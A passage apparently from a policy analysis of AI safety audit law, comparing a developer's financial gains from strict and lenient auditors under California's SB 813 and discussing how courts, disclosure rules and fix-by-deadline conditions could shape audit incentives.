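| Developer's gain if both audits earn full protection | $20 million | $46.5 million |
| Developer's gain if the lenient audit earns a quarter of the protection | $20 million | $9.4 million |

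When the law treats every pass alike, the developer does far better with the lenient auditor. The calculation leaves out the accidents that the repairs would prevent. Preventing them is a reason to choose the strict auditor, but legal protection also weakens that reason, because the developer would pay less of the cost of an accident.

SB 813's rule is safer than a presumption because a court can give a careless audit little weight. But the judge or jury must be able to recognise that the audit was careless, and they may defer to a verifier with a state licence. A legislature could allow an audit as evidence in the developer's favour only if it discloses its scope, the developer's refusals and redactions, and what the developer did about each finding. The legislature could also make the protection depend on fixing serious problems by a deadline. An auditor who found nothing would then help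 the developer less, although developers might start to favour auditors who reported many trivial faults.

An unfavourable audit could also become evidence for people suing the developer. SB 813 leaves audits voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can avoid creating that evidence by not commissioning an audit. Illinois will require audits of its largest developers starting in 2028.
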